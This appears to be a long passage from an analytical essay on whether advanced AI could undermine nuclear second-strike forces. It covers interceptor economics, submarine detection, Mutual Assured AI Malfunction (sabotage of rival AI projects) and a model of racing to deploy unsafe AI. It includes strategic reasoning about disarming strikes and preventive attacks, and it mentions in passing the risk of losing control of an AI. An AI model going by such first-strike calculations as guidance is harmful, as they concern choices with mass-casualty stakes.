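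Gavin's argument about allies is harder to answer. The United States had promised to defend West Germany against stronger conventional forces, with nuclear weapons if necessary. If the United States had accepted that any nuclear war would destroy it, West Germans might have stopped believing the promise and built their own bomb, which could have provoked a war with the Soviet Union. To keep the promise believable, American governments looked for some nuclear advantage. After the treaties of 1972, they spent heavily on the MX missile, more accurate submarine missiles and other weapons that could threaten Soviet forces.

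Kent accepted that this conflict was real, but Davis thought people exaggerated it. He argued that a limited attack on Soviet army bases or power stations would put as much pressure on Soviet leaders as one on silos, so the threat depended more on American willingness to carry it out than on an ability to destroy missiles. He also pointed out that few supporters of the alliance guarantee thought a disarming strike was possible. Davis's answer is convincing for 1989, when neither side could disarm the other, but less so for 1961, when the American advantage was large enough for officials to plan a disarming strike and for Soviet leaders to fear one.

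Gavin also asks why governments needed difficult negotiations if nuclear weapons made stability easy to achieve. The answer probably changed over time. Bombers on open airfields in the 1950s urgently needed protection, while stability could have survived many mistakes with the forces that Kent scored in the late 1980s. A treaty is much more useful in the first situation than in the second, but it can do harm in either if it limits the weapons that would survive a first strike.

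Payne and Dodge (2021), in *The Strategic Stability Dialogue*, object that nobody can call a weapon stabilising without knowing what its owner wants. The same missile can defend existing borders or help a government change them. They argue that Cold War strategists assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans, and that Russia may now threaten to use nuclear weapons, or even use a few, to win a regional war. Russia might not believe that the United States would respond by destroying Russian society, so Payne and Dodge want a wider range of American nuclear options.

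They are right that secure submarines do not solve this problem, since a government may use a few weapons for gain without expecting to disarm its rival. But vulnerable forces are still dangerous. An aggressive rival is more likely than a cautious one to take advantage of exposed bombers, so a government that distrusts its rival's aims has even more reason to protect its own weapons. The disagreement is about whether to protect the rival's weapons too, and the answer depends on how likely the rival is to attack from ambition rather than from fear.

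The two sides are closer on missile defence than they sound. Payne and Dodge want protection against countries such as North Korea and Iran, whose decisions they think the United States cannot predict with confidence. Kent and Thaler had allowed for a small defence against third countries, provided that it could not also stop a large rival's retaliation, already weakened by a first strike.

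## Judging whether advanced AI would expose nuclear forces

In 1990 a missile defence able to stop even a weakened retaliation would have cost far too much to build, so the danger that Kent and Thaler described remained theoretical. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could make such defences affordable by the mid-2030s, along with the satellites and underwater drones that an attacker would need to find hidden weapons. If he is right, the submarines and missiles of a country that falls far behind in AI could become almost as exposed as bombers on an open airfield were in the 1950s.

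Pimpale lists six things that an attacker must achieve together:

1. Prevent the victim from launching on warning.
2. Find and sink every missile submarine at sea within minutes.
3. Find and destroy the missile launchers that Russia and China carry on trucks.
4. Destroy every silo, which takes almost a direct hit.
5. Shoot down the missiles that survive.
6. Overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

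He thinks cost has protected nuclear forces more than physics has. The fifth task also makes the others easier, because an attacker with a good missile defence can intercept a few weapons that its strike misses.

Some threats to nuclear forces need little help from AI. A submarine close to the coast can fire a missile on a low path that covers 2,000 km in about 10 minutes. Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a reply. Better accuracy could also weaken the reluctance to attack, because it allows smaller warheads. A warhead that usually lands within 50 metres of a silo needs about 5 kilotons of explosive power to destroy it, and one that lands within 10 to 15 metres needs only 0.3 kilotons. Pimpale thinks such small warheads could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Moral aversion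 helped to restrain American leaders in 1962, and an attack that killed fewer people would remove part of that restraint.

### The price of an interceptor

The *cost-exchange ratio* compares the price of an extra weapon with what the other side must spend to counter it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles easily wins the competition. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile's stays at $1 million, the side building interceptors wins.

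| Price of one interceptor | Cost of 100 extra missiles | Cost of 100 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| $1 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100,000 | $100 million | $10 million |

The example assumes that interceptors become a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper. That corresponds only to the middle row, where neither side has an advantage.

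Even the bottom row assumes that one interceptor is enough for each missile. Present American interceptors have about a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four raises the chance of a hit to 96 per cent, if their failures are independent, and at $100,000 each, four would still cost less than the missile. But if the missile also releases ten decoys that the defence can't tell from the warhead, the defence has to fire 44 interceptors at 11 objects. That would cost $4.4 million, making the missile cheaper than the defence again.

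Pimpale bases his expected savings partly on the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, and another 21 or 22 per cent on administration, legal work and sales. If AI did all this work for free, costs would fall by half to two-thirds. To cut total costs tenfold, the companies would also have to cut production costs by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale thinks large savings are possible there too, because production includes a lot of engineering and testing. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. But in the longer study, Pimpale calls mass production a central uncertainty, because much of what factory workers know has never been written down for an AI to learn.

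Most interceptors in orbit are also over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Pimpale estimates that it takes about 10,000 to stop one missile soon after launch, and 100,000 to stop ten fired from the same place. He puts the cost of 100,000 at about $20 billion, half for building at $100,000 each and half for launching at $100 per kilogram. At the present launch price of about $1,600 per kilogram, the launches alone would cost $160 billion.

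On his own figures, each extra missile that a submarine can fire in quick succession forces the other side to spend another $2 billion. If the missile costs $1 million, as in his example, the ratio is 2,000 to 1 in favour of the missile. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, gives a lower figure of about 1,600 orbiting interceptors for one North Korean missile, which still leaves a ratio of 320 to 1. The ratio is better for the defender against truck-mounted launchers, because each carries a single missile and they are usually spread out.

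Even if stopping a missile costs far more than building one, the expense might not matter to an attacker that had already destroyed nearly all of its rival's nuclear forces. The United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence, so it could afford $20 billion to stop ten surviving missiles. Today it lacks the interceptors to do so. If it fired four of its 44 ground-based interceptors at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads, while a single surviving submarine with ten missiles could fire 80.

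Other cost estimates are much higher. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the United States might spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defence that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. His figure and Pimpale's $20 billion describe different systems, but the gap is so large that we would learn a great deal about who is right from the price of the first few thousand mass-produced interceptors.

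### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

An attacker that misses one submarine may lose dozens of cities. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a country has five submarines at sea and its rival has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. The chance of sinking all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, so the chance that at least one escapes is nearly one in four.

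Seawater blocks almost all radar and radio waves, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines. Winter-Levy notes that modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. Pimpale discusses radar satellites that look for wakes on the surface, lasers that can detect a submarine down to about 200 metres, and underwater drones that follow a submarine once something else has found it. But a slow, deep submarine leaves little wake, clouds and sea ice block the lasers, and a submarine's magnetic signal fades with the cube of distance. Pimpale thinks that no single method would be enough, but that a country with a large lead in AI could build a useful combination in two to four years, since much of the work is software.

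Winter-Levy doubts that combining the data would be so easy. Shipping is making the oceans noisier, most underwater drones run out of power quickly, and a rival can sabotage sensors in its home waters. It can also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Both Winter-Levy and Pimpale cite a 2025 study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale accepts that this may be right if both sides' technology improves together, but his argument is about a world in which one side gets many years ahead.

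*AI and International Security*, by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), describes a hypothetical in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, sensing would have made a century of progress at the old rate. The United States is planning 12 new Columbia-class missile submarines, and before the last one went on its first patrol, the science would be 50 years beyond what anyone had expected by the time that submarine retired. The paper offers this as a way to think about planning, and it lists how fast AI will advance military science as an open question.

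The United States has tracked a rival's submarines before. In the 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarines had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range, and American microphones on the seabed picked them up. When the Soviet Union built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines in guarded waters near home, the US Navy followed them there. Pimpale quotes a commander of the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, who said that the navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". This is good evidence that submarines are not inherently safe. But the United States seems to have lost this advantage since, and even when the advantage was greatest, the country would still have faced Soviet missiles on land.

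Mobile launchers are easier to find because they are trucks, and in peacetime Russia and China keep them at known bases. Radar satellites can already pick out moving vehicles of that size, and the United States plans to launch the first of a new set of these satellites in 2028. Winter-Levy considers this a natural task for AI because satellites collect more images than human analysts can examine.

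The countermeasures are also simple. A country can cover a few hundred miles of remote road with metal mesh to block radar and cloth to block cameras. Pimpale thinks this could take only weeks or months. The attacker might then use lasers to detect exhaust gas coming through the mesh, and the defender might seal the resulting tunnels or switch to electric trucks. By then, he observes, the launchers would be confined to something like the expensive shelters that the United States considered for the MX. They might survive, but they would no longer be cheap or free to roam.

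### Coin tosses, decoys and smuggled bombs

Fearon, whose bargaining model showed how a first-strike advantage can ruin a settlement, thinks even far more capable AI would not make a disarming strike reliable. His chapter in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues considers everything from present AI to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He complains that people often imagine an AI with whatever power it would need to defeat the latest safeguard. He admits he would have no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's generals, but says the country might then have several bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

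Some limits on prediction would hold for any intelligence. If a general chooses a direction of attack by tossing a coin in a private room, no AI can work out the result before the order goes out, because it lacks the information. A submarine captain could choose a course the same way, which would keep an AI from predicting it but wouldn't stop a drone that is already following the submarine.

Countries have options besides the Soviet, and now Russian, style of dispersal. Fearon relays Andrew Lim's suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, countries could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where hostile submarines can't follow. By Pimpale's figures, a one-megaton depth charge destroys a submarine within 2.25 miles, an area of about 16 square miles. Covering all of Lake Superior would take roughly 2,000 depth charges, while the much smaller Lake Qinghai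 would take about 110, so this idea helps some countries far more than others.

Fearon also doubts that an attacker could disable a rival's command system for long. The rival can disconnect its most important computers from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, pointed out in the same interview as Winter-Levy that bunkers 700 metres underground are hard to destroy even when everyone knows where they are. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country.

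A perfect missile defence would not stop bombers, nuclear torpedoes or bombs smuggled in by ship. Fearon notes that governments have never managed to keep out illegal drugs. He thinks they would need something close to mind control to be confident of stopping nuclear weapons from arriving by any of these routes.

Edward Geist of RAND makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book on AI and nuclear war. As Fearon summarises it, Geist argues that it may be impossible for any computer, even a quantum one, to combine the data needed for a disarming strike, and that defenders can use decoys to make the task as hard as they like. Geist and Alvin Moon have since proposed a framework for finding such limits in the laws of physics and the theory of computation.

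If three sensors each report ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways for a computer to match the reports that refer to the same object. Adding ten decoys raises that number to about 6 × 10³⁶, which is too many to check one by one.

However, computers often find good answers to such problems without checking every possibility. Results of this kind usually show that no method can guarantee the best answer quickly in every case, and an attacker might settle for a method that is nearly always right. Winter-Levy thinks the technical problems are very hard but is unsure whether he would go as far as Geist. The argument is strongest if the attacker needs certainty. Its more solid part is the point about missing information, because extra computing power cannot find a submarine in the data if no sensor has picked it up.

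Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon treats a threat as less serious because it is hard to imagine. Before modern medicine, viruses killed people who could not have imagined them. Rendall and colleagues also compare humans guessing what superintelligence could do to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The objection is a good reason not to be too confident in any list of countermeasures. But it gives no reason to expect AI to find submarines in particular, and a government still has to decide which dangers to spend money on.

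### Which side adapts faster

Winter-Levy and Pimpale agree that a country with enough time can usually protect its forces, but they disagree about how much time it will have. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast a threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes faster, the state may be exposed for periods, even if it could have protected itself a few years later.

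Pimpale thinks writing software is the best-established way AI speeds up research. He cites a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, on which AI systems in 2026 could complete hour-long tasks with 80 per cent accuracy. If the trend holds, systems in the early 2030s should be able to complete tasks lasting several days. This supports his view that AI could do much of the design work for sensors and interceptors by the mid-2030s.

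It is much less informative about building them. Engineers still have to run physical experiments, and Pimpale accepts that these would limit the pace even if the AI were perfect. He allows three to five years to build a missile defence. Fearon adds that a new weapon requires thousands of small decisions by people and organisations that want different things. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it.

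Large construction projects also give a rival time to respond, because anyone can see satellites going into orbit or interceptors being launched by the thousand. An improvement in the software that interprets existing data would not be visible, and Winter-Levy thinks a dangerous period could therefore begin without the threatened state noticing. It may be just as bad if a fearful government goes on believing in a capability that nobody has. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the missile gap did not exist, but no photograph could show that a rival's software is unable to find submarines.

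*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches a conclusion between Pimpale's and Fearon's. Its author expects nuclear weapons to give a lagging state time, which is useful only if that state has its own AI industry. China could use the time to develop better protection. Russia has a much larger arsenal but little ability to compete in AI, so it might slowly lose its position. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome. Considering each state separately seems better than asking whether AI will end deterrence everywhere. But the paper probably underrates cheap countermeasures such as netting and decoys, which Russia could build without advanced AI.

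### A strike that only limits the damage

Most of this debate is about whether an attacker could destroy every weapon. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, although a navy can test its sensors on its own submarines. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate every Chinese nuclear weapon.

An incentive to strike first requires much less than certainty. Suppose the leading state would lose 100 cities in a full attack by its rival, and would still lose 90 if it struck first. In Ellsberg's terms its critical risk is 90 per cent, so it should wait unless it believes the chance of an attack is higher than that. If AI helped it to destroy most of the rival's missiles and intercept some of the rest, it might lose only 20 cities by striking first. It would still prefer peace, but its critical risk would have fallen to 20 per cent, and in a severe crisis it might believe the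 chance of an attack was higher than that.

Winter-Levy describes the same disagreement among nuclear specialists. Many academics think a strike that leaves 10 per cent of a large arsenal intact is useless, while American governments have long thought it worth trying to limit the damage. Blackett and Wohlstetter had this argument in the early 1960s. Fearon argues persuasively that a disarming strike would not be reliable, but his argument is less reassuring about a crisis in which leaders no longer expect peace.

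The missile defence Pimpale considers feasible would make this worse. He thinks it could stop a few dozen surviving missiles but not an intact arsenal. The leading state would then be fairly safe if it struck first and badly exposed if it waited, the combination Kent and Thaler warned about.

### Expecting to lose the deterrent

A lagging state may act before anyone knows whether its forces are in danger. Pimpale expects frightened governments to build more weapons, shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning, even while the other side's projects are unfinished. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fear of a disarming strike could lead to an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

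Governments have reacted early to possible threats in the past. Russia developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences, even though they could not have stopped its existing missiles. China protested when the United States placed a missile-defence battery in South Korea, because the battery might help tell Chinese warheads from decoys. During the Cold War, Soviet intelligence officers ran an operation called RYAN to look for subtle signs that the United States was preparing to attack.

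Dispersing weapons is probably the safest response. A state that keeps more submarines at sea and its launchers away from their bases prevents the easiest version of Pimpale's attack, which relies on finding most of the arsenal in port or at base. But Winter-Levy warns that launchers driven faster to avoid detection will have more accidents, and that giving junior officers the authority to launch, in case headquarters is destroyed, makes an unauthorised launch more likely. Building more weapons works for a while, but becomes a losing strategy if AI turns the cost ratio against the lagging state.

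The state could also attack preventively, while it still can, even if it does not fear that the rival is about to strike. Suppose that secure peace is worth 1, peace under a rival that could disarm the state is worth 0.4, and nuclear war is worth 0. Destroying the rival's new satellites has a 75 per cent chance of restoring a secure peace, worth 0.9 after subtracting the losses from the attack, and a 25 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. Attacking is therefore worth 0.675, compared with 0.4 for accepting peace under that rival.

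| Believed chance of losing the deterrent | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | wait |
| 50% | 0.70 | wait |
| 80% | 0.52 | attack |

The choice changes at about 54 per cent. It depends only on what the state's leaders expect, so a forecast is just as dangerous if it is wrong.

A nuclear first strike would be a much worse choice for the lagging state, because the leading state could still retaliate. In this example it would make sense only if living under a stronger rival seemed almost as bad as nuclear war. Attacks on satellites or sabotage of the rival's AI projects are more plausible because they might work without destroying both countries.

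Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that even these would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them risking war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a state might take such a risk again if it could see its rival's AI improving explosively.

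A treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale thinks the leading state would have no reason to sign, since only the lagging state would gain. That seems too pessimistic, because the leading state also gains if its rival no longer has a reason to attack early. In his longer study, Pimpale himself suggests the leading state could put some of its older military technology in escrow, to be released to the rival if the leading state broke the agreement. Schelling had the same idea when he proposed buying a padlock for a partner who could not afford one.

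The danger from reciprocal fear is different because it arises in a crisis, once some forces are already exposed. Suppose the leading state has the critical risk of 20 per cent from the earlier example. The lagging state, afraid of being disarmed, puts its missiles on a faster launch procedure, and the chance that it fires by mistake during the crisis rises from 1 per cent to 5. That is well below 20 per cent. But if better AI has reduced the number of cities the leading state would lose by striking first from 20 to 4, its critical risk is only 4 per cent, and the lagging state's precaution has given it a reason to attack. Fearon thinks this kind of fear is a more likely cause of war than a planned strike in peacetime.

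A measure that removes one of these motives can strengthen the other. If a state secretly hid nuclear bombs in its rival's harbours, as Fearon suggests a desperate government might, it would no longer need to attack early to save its deterrent. But those bombs could also destroy cities without warning. If the rival found one during a crisis, it would have good reason to think an attack had begun.

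## Judging whether AI projects invite a first strike

A state that fears losing its deterrent to a rival's AI could attack the project before it produces anything dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that major powers would threaten such attacks, and that the threats could stop any of them from trying to dominate the rest. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation.

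### Who threatens what

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in answer to critics. If only one state had superintelligence, it could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might escape nuclear deterrence. Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use such an AI only for peaceful purposes. If the state lost control of the AI, its allies would be in danger too. Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, because it could quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

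Under MAIM, any capable state that sees a rival heading this way threatens to disrupt the project. It first spies to learn how far the rival has got. It can then secretly sabotage a training run, move on to heavier cyberattacks and, as a last resort, destroy data centres with missiles. The plan also includes inspections and talks about which projects are unacceptable. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the plan would also put data centres in rural areas, where an attack would endanger fewer civilians.

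Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, but it is mostly preventive, because the attacker fears what the rival will be able to do later.

The threat works only if AI projects stay open to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think these projects are very exposed now. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They want states to avoid protecting projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They think a hidden and heavily protected project would cause panic, whereas one that rivals can see and damage is a weak bid for dominance.

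### What a data centre resembles

Wohlstetter gave the opposite advice about bombers because he thought exposed bombers invited attack. Mazarr objects to MAIM on these grounds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would make first strikes an accepted policy.

The comparison with bombers is only partly right. An attacker who destroys a country's bombers also destroys its means of hitting back. If China wrecked every large American data centre, the United States would still have its missiles, submarines and cyber units, and could wreck China's data centres in return.

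Suppose peace with both AI projects running is worth 1 to each state. If each can always hit back, an attack by either leaves both projects in ruins, which is worth 0.5 to each. Striking first is then no better than being struck, so Ellsberg's critical risk is (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 100 per cent. But if each state's AI also runs its cyber forces and air defences, a surprise attack could cripple the victim's ability to retaliate. The attacker would then keep its own project and get 0.9, while the victim would get 0.2. The critical risk falls to (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.2), or about 13 per cent.

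Wohlstetter's rule applies to the forces that would retaliate for an attack on data centres, and to the data centres themselves once those forces depend on them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, because a state would sabotage a project to remove a threat, not to punish an attack. They are right that the threat of sabotage does not rely on retaliation, but if neither side could retaliate, leaving data centres exposed, as they recommend, would give both a reason to strike first.

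AI Frontiers describes a spiral much like the one between Schelling's householder and burglar. Leaders reason that their rival will attack if it thinks they are close to superintelligence, that they will lose if attacked, and that they must therefore attack first. Yet bombing the rival's data centres would not protect their own from the rival's missiles. The spiral is a serious danger only where attacking first would also weaken the rival's ability to retaliate.

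A data centre is also quite different from a city held hostage. A government that refrained from nuclear attack could expect to keep its cities, and losing them would be far worse than giving up the attack. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) pointed out that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose halting is worth 0, winning the race 1, and losing the project to sabotage −0.1 because of the wasted investment. Racing is the better choice if the project has more than a 9 per cent chance of escaping sabotage. To deter the state from racing, a saboteur who succeeded half the time would have to inflict a loss as large as the prize.

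Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that keeps racing. Early sabotage shows the state how seriously its rivals take the matter, and guarding against more sabotage uses up money that would have gone into research. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM can slow a project down, but that is a weaker claim than saying it deters the state.

An AI project most closely resembles a weapon still under construction, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A half-built weapon cannot strike back, but it may become impossible to stop once it is finished. Mazarr notes that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could block the attack. Its rival therefore has to act early, while the evidence is weak, and the builder has good reason to work fast and in secret.

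### What would survive

An AI project consists of data centres, the chips inside them and the *model weights*, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI. Data centres are the easiest part to find. But Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that the victim could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere. The delay would depend largely on the supply of chips.

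Weights are much harder to destroy than missiles because anyone who has them can copy them, and a single surviving copy preserves the whole model. If ten copies are in separate places and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The surviving copy would still need many chips to run a recursion, so an attack on the data centres would delay the project rather than end it.

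A delay alone can change who is ahead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in the years up to 2025. With that gap, an attack that set the leader back twelve months would leave it six months behind and give it the same reason for sabotage that its rival had before. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models their competition as a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but sabotage by both sides is the dominant equilibrium, and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable.

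The lagging state could also steal the leader's model weights. Wildeford and Delaney think China very likely could, which would let it keep up and make American domination less likely. In a comment on their article, a defender of MAIM argued that theft is a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap. That seems right, since the gap is what creates the motive for an attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that no fixed threshold makes a state supreme if it gets there a week early.

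Better security for model weights could therefore make a violent attack more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. But each theft creates another copy, possibly held by someone less careful, so theft does not reduce the danger of losing control of AI.

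### Seeing the danger in time

Leaders must recognise a dangerous project to sabotage it in time. AI Frontiers notes that chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but that progress may come from better algorithms, which are not easy to count. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials by releasing R1, a model that had cost much less than the leading American ones. American analysts might also wrongly conclude that China was racing to superintelligence when it was stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service.

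Even fairly good intelligence would produce many such mistakes. Suppose that 5 of a rival's 100 large projects are dangerous, and that analysts flag 80 per cent of the dangerous projects and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. They would flag 4 dangerous projects and 19 harmless ones, so an attack on a flagged project would hit a harmless one more than four times out of five.

Nuclear weapons were easier to detect than superintelligence would be. After the first Soviet test, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters. Even then, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, some senior American officials did not believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence. When an AI becomes superintelligent, there will probably be no such sample to collect.

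Wildeford and Delaney also object that MAIM has no clear red line. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the line. They say that in most projections it takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack.

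The example of the power grid is less helpful than it seems, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas a data centre running a recursion might look like any other from outside. Laboratories already use AI to assist their research, so the shift to fully autonomous research may be gradual even for the people doing it. Inspectors inside the data centres could help a great deal, but a state would have to let them in.

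An attack could also lead to a much larger war. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 American nuclear policy review as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If the Chinese government took this seriously, it might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States might expect this and dismiss China's threats as a bluff.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that states would have reasons to attack each other's projects even if nobody had thought of MAIM. They are right that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments anyway. But MAIM would add to the danger if governments publicly committed to attacking on uncertain evidence, since backing down would then be harder.

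### Protecting the projects instead

Mazarr would protect AI projects much as Wohlstetter wanted to protect bombers, by dispersing and concealing them, strengthening the sites and keeping spare capacity. He also wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States to invest enough to avoid falling far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

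Schelling's case for protecting a rival's weapons did not cover weapons that could disarm the other side. If an AI project could produce a way to destroy the other side's nuclear forces, protecting it would be more like putting the MX missile in a silo that Soviet warheads could not destroy.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, unevenly across fields, so that no single project would give its owner a decisive lead. He notes that Chinese experts, by most reports, also see the competition as gradual. If they are right, protection is the better policy. But if recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a decisive one within months, a rival would have a strong reason to attack before the new defences were finished.

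States also have ordinary reasons to guard their data centres, such as the threat from terrorists, thieves and other criminals. If a state defied warnings and heavily protected its data centres, Hendrycks and Khoja would take that as confirmation of hostile intent, but a frightened government could easily misread a sensible precaution that way.

### The suicide region

A state might also endanger everyone without attacking anybody, by releasing an unsafe AI before its rival does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models this as a race between two states and compares it with a nuclear first strike. In this model, "preemption" means deploying an AI first.

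In the nuclear case, V is the value of a successful strike, π is the chance of success, D is the cost of failure and I is the cost of making the attack. Striking is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and waiting is worth 0 because peace continues. The strike therefore pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

In the AI race, π is the chance that the AI is safe, and D is the harm a catastrophe would do to each state. Deploying first is again worth πV − (1 − π)D − I. If a state waits, its rival deploys instead. The waiting state then gets none of the prize V but faces the same risk of catastrophe, so waiting is worth −(1 − π)D. The term −(1 − π)D appears in both expressions and cancels, so deploying is better whenever V > I/π. The table uses I = 1 and D = 100.

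| Chance of success (π) | A nuclear strike pays if the prize is above | Deploying AI first is better if the prize is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 910 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 2 |
| 0.99 | about 2 | about 1 |

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the *suicide region*. If the prize is 50 and the AI has an even chance of being safe, deploying is worth 25 − 50 − 1 = −26, and letting the rival deploy is worth −50. Each state therefore rushes to deploy, although both would get 0 if neither did. At even odds, making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the nuclear threshold from 102 to 1,002 but leaves the AI threshold at 2.

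The contrast depends on assuming that, if a state waits, a nuclear rival stays peaceful but an AI rival deploys. If the AI rival instead deploys with probability q, the AI threshold becomes (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π. At even odds of safety, the threshold is 2 if the rival is certain to deploy, 12 if the chance is 90 per cent, 52 if it is 50 per cent, and 102, as in the nuclear case, if the rival is certain to wait. Nuclear rivals who expected an attack would also have much less reason to hold back, which is the problem Schelling started from.

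Tan accepts that the model describes a race already under way. An earlier RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon covers the stage before a race starts. In that model, restraint by both sides can be stable if the harm from an unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

Tan also assumes that the loser cannot retaliate, because the winner's AI would dominate it in every field. That would not be true on the day of deployment. Pimpale defines a decisive advantage as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal without suffering unacceptable damage, and even he forecasts that building the necessary weapons would take years. In the meantime, the loser could still resist an invasion or an ultimatum. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, leave open whether advanced AI would break nuclear deterrence at all.

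But the loser would be unlikely to start a nuclear war just because its rival had switched on an AI. Its weapons would mainly limit what the winner could take, which in this model is only a weak restraint. At even odds of safety, leaving the loser with a quarter of the prize raises the threshold from 2 to 4. The loser would need to keep 49.5 per cent of the prize to raise the threshold to 202, the level that would be best for both states together. Retaliation that hurt both sides equally would cancel out, just as the catastrophe does.

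The model also leaves out sabotage before deployment. A state that expected to lose everything would have a strong reason to attack its rival's project first, so Tan's premise makes MAIM's threats more believable. The model also exposes a problem with the inspections that MAIM's supporters want. Tan finds that good monitoring calms a race in its early stages, because each side can see that the other is not close. Near the end, however, a lagging state that can see it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe AI in desperation.

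### When two states are nearly level

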